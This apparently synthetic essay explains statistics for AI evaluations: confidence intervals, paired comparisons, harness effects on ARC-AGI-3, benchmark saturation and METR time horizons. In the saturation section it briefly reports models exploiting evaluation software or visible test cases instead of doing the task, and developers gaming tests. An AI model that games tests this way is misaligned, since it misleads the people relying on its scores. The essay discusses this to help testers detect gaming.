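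Ulurmak and Kurban argue against merging a model's capability, its robustness and its developer's openness about risks into a single safety score. Their main evidence is that companies test safety with different attacks, numbers of tries and judges. Weighting the scores can't fix this, because they don't measure the same thing for each model. The objection is weaker when one tester has run every candidate under the same conditions, as the messaging service has. It applies fully to a public leaderboard built from companies' own reports, whose readers also have different needs. Such a leaderboard should publish the separate results and the test conditions, so that readers can leave out the figures that aren't comparable and weight the rest.

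## What simple metrics offer and what they hide

Accuracy, exact match and attack success rate are all simple proportions, which makes them easy to understand. Any reader can follow the statement that filter B caught 30 of 50 reworded threats, while a weighted score means little until someone explains its weights.

Anyone with the outputs and the answer key can recompute a simple metric such as accuracy in seconds. An LLM judge costs money to run, and its verdicts may change when its provider updates the model, whereas the accuracy of a saved set of answers stays the same. Readers can also trace the score to individual test items. If B catches 30 of 50 reworded threats, or 60%, they can read the 20 it missed and may find that all of them use the same slang.

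A metric with a simple formula may not have a meaningful unit. BLEU is quick and easy to calculate, but an editor can't tell from a score of 0.411 how many sentences are wrong or how long they will take to fix. "Twenty missed threats out of 50" has a unit that people can picture. A weighted total of errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms, does too, although it takes longer to explain.

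A share can also measure the wrong thing, as accuracy does when it ranks filter C above B. The counts behind it make that mistake easy to find. Reporting the share of each class that the filter gets right is an equally simple remedy.

### How much of a score is luck

Sampling error is easy to calculate for a share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from all the items that testers could have used. If a system succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

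$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}\qquad\qquad \hat p\pm1.96\times SE.$$

With a standard error of about 7 points, B's catch rate on the 50 reworded threats is therefore 60%, give or take about 14 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many threats. The margin covers only chance variation in which threats were sampled. If the people who reworded the threats write differently from real senders, adding 5,000 more of their rewordings won't correct for that difference.

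The formula breaks down on small tests. If a filter catches 20 threats out of 20, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, but the problem is worse on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to calculate. With $z=1.96$, it is

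$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 30 out of 50, it runs from 46% to 72%, close to what the simpler formula gives. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the simpler formula works well on tests with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small tests.

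Both formulas assume independent items. Suppose the 50 reworded threats were really ten threats with five rewordings each, and B always caught either all five versions or none. The test would then contain only ten independent results, and the margin would be about 30 points instead of 14. Most groups of related items fall between these extremes. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average score, the standard error that allows for groups is

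$$SE_{\text{grouped}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\text{ in group}}(s_i-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}.$$

Miller compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points with questions grouped by passage and 0.44 without grouping. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.46. With few groups, even the grouped formula gives intervals that are too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ. Collecting threats from more senders is usually better than writing more versions of each one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this principle to planning a test's precision from earlier results.

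Running a model ten times on 50 questions doesn't produce 500 independent results. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the error across questions. In an example where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per question cut the standard error by about 30%, and unlimited runs would cut it by only 42%. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but may not reduce the error, because the model may then always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time.

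### Comparing two systems on the same items

Filter A caught 20 of the reworded threats and B caught 30. If the testers had used a different set of 50 threats for each filter, B's lead would be 20 points, give or take 19. But both filters faced the same threats, so the testers can compare them threat by threat. Let $a$ be the number of threats that only A caught and $b$ the number that only B caught. The standard error of B's lead is

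$$\frac1n\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}.$$

Here are two sets of results that would give the same totals:

| | Both caught | Only A | Only B | Neither | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters catch similar threats | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 ± 11 points |
| Filters catch different threats | 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 20 ± 24 points |

In the first row, B caught everything that A caught and ten more. If the filters were equally good, the chance of all ten differences favouring the same filter would be 1 in 512. In the second row, the lead could easily be luck. Both rows give the same scores, 40% against 60%, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

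Systems usually find the same items hard, so a paired comparison is normally more precise than an unpaired one. Miller illustrates this with two invented models. The first leads by 2.5 points on a maths test but trails by 3.1 on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual maths test. The second model wins more tests, but only the first model's lead on the first maths test is statistically significant. Miller thinks a careful analyst would therefore prefer the first model, but this goes too far because the confidence intervals for the other two tests still include leads of 6 or 7 points for the second model.

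Testers can use the same reasoning to decide how many questions a test needs. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a paired test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. A 50-question test can reveal large differences but is a poor way to choose between two systems that perform similarly.

### The same model in two setups

An error calculation can't correct for a difference in how testers ran the systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out for itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so only with a special test setup. The same model scored 70.3% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used its standard setup.

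ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its results for the previous version. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted setup.

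The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes OpenAI's score to the harness, which is the software around a model. But the 62.7% also came from a harness. OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off old parts of the conversation, although OpenAI trains and deploys its models with that reasoning retained. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

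The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, although those conditions can suit one model's training better than another's. The adapted score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's software with those features switched on. Comparing scores from different setups is misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard setup, but comparing that with Astra's 99.9% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the setup, and the comparable figure is 62.7%.

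The test also measures how many actions a model needs compared with human players, so Astra's 62.7% may not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

### When the top scores bunch together

Scores on simple metrics can saturate, just as an LLM judge's scores can bunch so closely that they are useless for choosing between models. If five filters each catch 49 or 50 of 50 plainly worded threats, the test can't rank those five, but it would still show that a sixth filter that caught only 35 was worse.

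Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, carried out the analysis of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban describe. They compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and calculated

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}\qquad \text{saturation}=e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is near 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with the error. The 29 benchmarks with bunched scores are those with an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

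That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by $n$, but this one divides by $\sqrt n$ so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the top five models score between 92% and 95% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error, the gap is 2.7 standard errors wide and the index falls below 0.001, which is in the lowest category. When the researchers tested this change, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

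Larger tests had lower saturation, but that is partly built into the formula, since the error shrinks as $n$ grows. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. There was also no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence that privacy doesn't help is weak.

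Saturation can be good news if the systems have mastered the task, but scores can also rise because developers aim at the test. A developer who knows the 50 threats in a test could put them on a blocklist and catch 100% of them without improving the filter. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report of models that exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. Simple metrics may be easier to game because everyone can see what raises the score, although developers have also tuned translation systems to complicated learned metrics. Testers can check for gaming by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty. A much lower score on these suggests that the system had learned the old items.

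A plateau below 100% may also come from faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant software projects in training. Someone has to read the failed items to find such faulty tests, and a metric that marks each item right or wrong shows which ones to read.

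### Time horizons as a readable unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure progress in a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people about eight hours, though the model may finish them much faster. Unlike BLEU, the time horizon has a clear unit, but calculating it is more complicated than applying BLEU's simple formula.

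foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take on each task, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. The usual curve for a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ controls how steeply success falls. The horizon for any other success level $p$ is

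$$h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/b}.$$

If $h$ is eight hours and $b$ is 1, the horizon is two hours at 80% success, 25 minutes at 95% and about five minutes at 99%. If $b$ is 2, the 80% horizon is four hours. Two models with the same published horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how long a task people can safely give them.

Testers can estimate a 50% horizon from a modest number of tasks, but a 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. A model with a 1% failure rate has an 82% chance of passing 20 tasks in a row, so most tests of that size couldn't distinguish it from a perfect one. If one of the 20 tasks were broken and unsolvable, the same model's measured failure rate would be at least 5%. But someone who wants to delegate work without checking it needs the stricter level, and it would be a serious mistake to assume that a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours can reliably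 do eight-hour tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimated horizon, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. If the recorded times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon reported as eight hours could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how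 fast they grow. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test for errors that grow with task length, which would affect the growth rate. Such errors could arise if, for instance, METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people.

Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

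The full title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Timing three people on one 27-hour task takes 81 hours of skilled work.

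The update also included tasks that require judgement, where a program can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well, but a manager can't tell from a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks whether a model could do 27 hours of research planning. Although the time horizon is a good way to follow progress on one kind of work, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to delegate a particular task.

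### What to report with a simple metric

A percentage is readable only if the reader knows how the testers got it. The messaging service could report filter B's result like this:

> At its standard threshold, Filter B (version 2.1) caught 30 of 50 threats after a person reworded each one once (60%; 95% Wilson interval 46% to 72%). It had missed five of those 50 before they were reworded. It also flagged 55 of 950 harmless messages, which were not reworded. Each message went through the filter once.

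This takes four sentences, and each detail prevents a particular misunderstanding. The raw counts let readers calculate a different metric or decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. Stating that the 50 threats include the five missed earlier makes the denominator clear, and changing the denominator can reverse a ranking by attack success rate. The version, threshold and number of rewordings describe the setup. For a language model, the description should also include the prompt, the temperature, the tools and what the model retains between requests. If the metric has variants, as F1 and ROUGE do, the report needs the formula or the exact name and settings of the program. If each item is run several times, the report should include the number of runs and whether the score is an average, the best run or the share of items that succeeded every time.

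Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards also show the spread of the top scores, and that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when they will revise or retire it. Miller recommends reporting the difference between each pair of systems with its standard error.

The most useful addition is a file with one row per test item, giving the item's group and the result of each run. Readers can use it to compare two systems item by item, account for related items and check whether the failures have something in common. Because developers could train on published items, testers can keep the texts private and identify each item by a code number. Readers could still do every calculation, but they would have to trust the testers' answer key.
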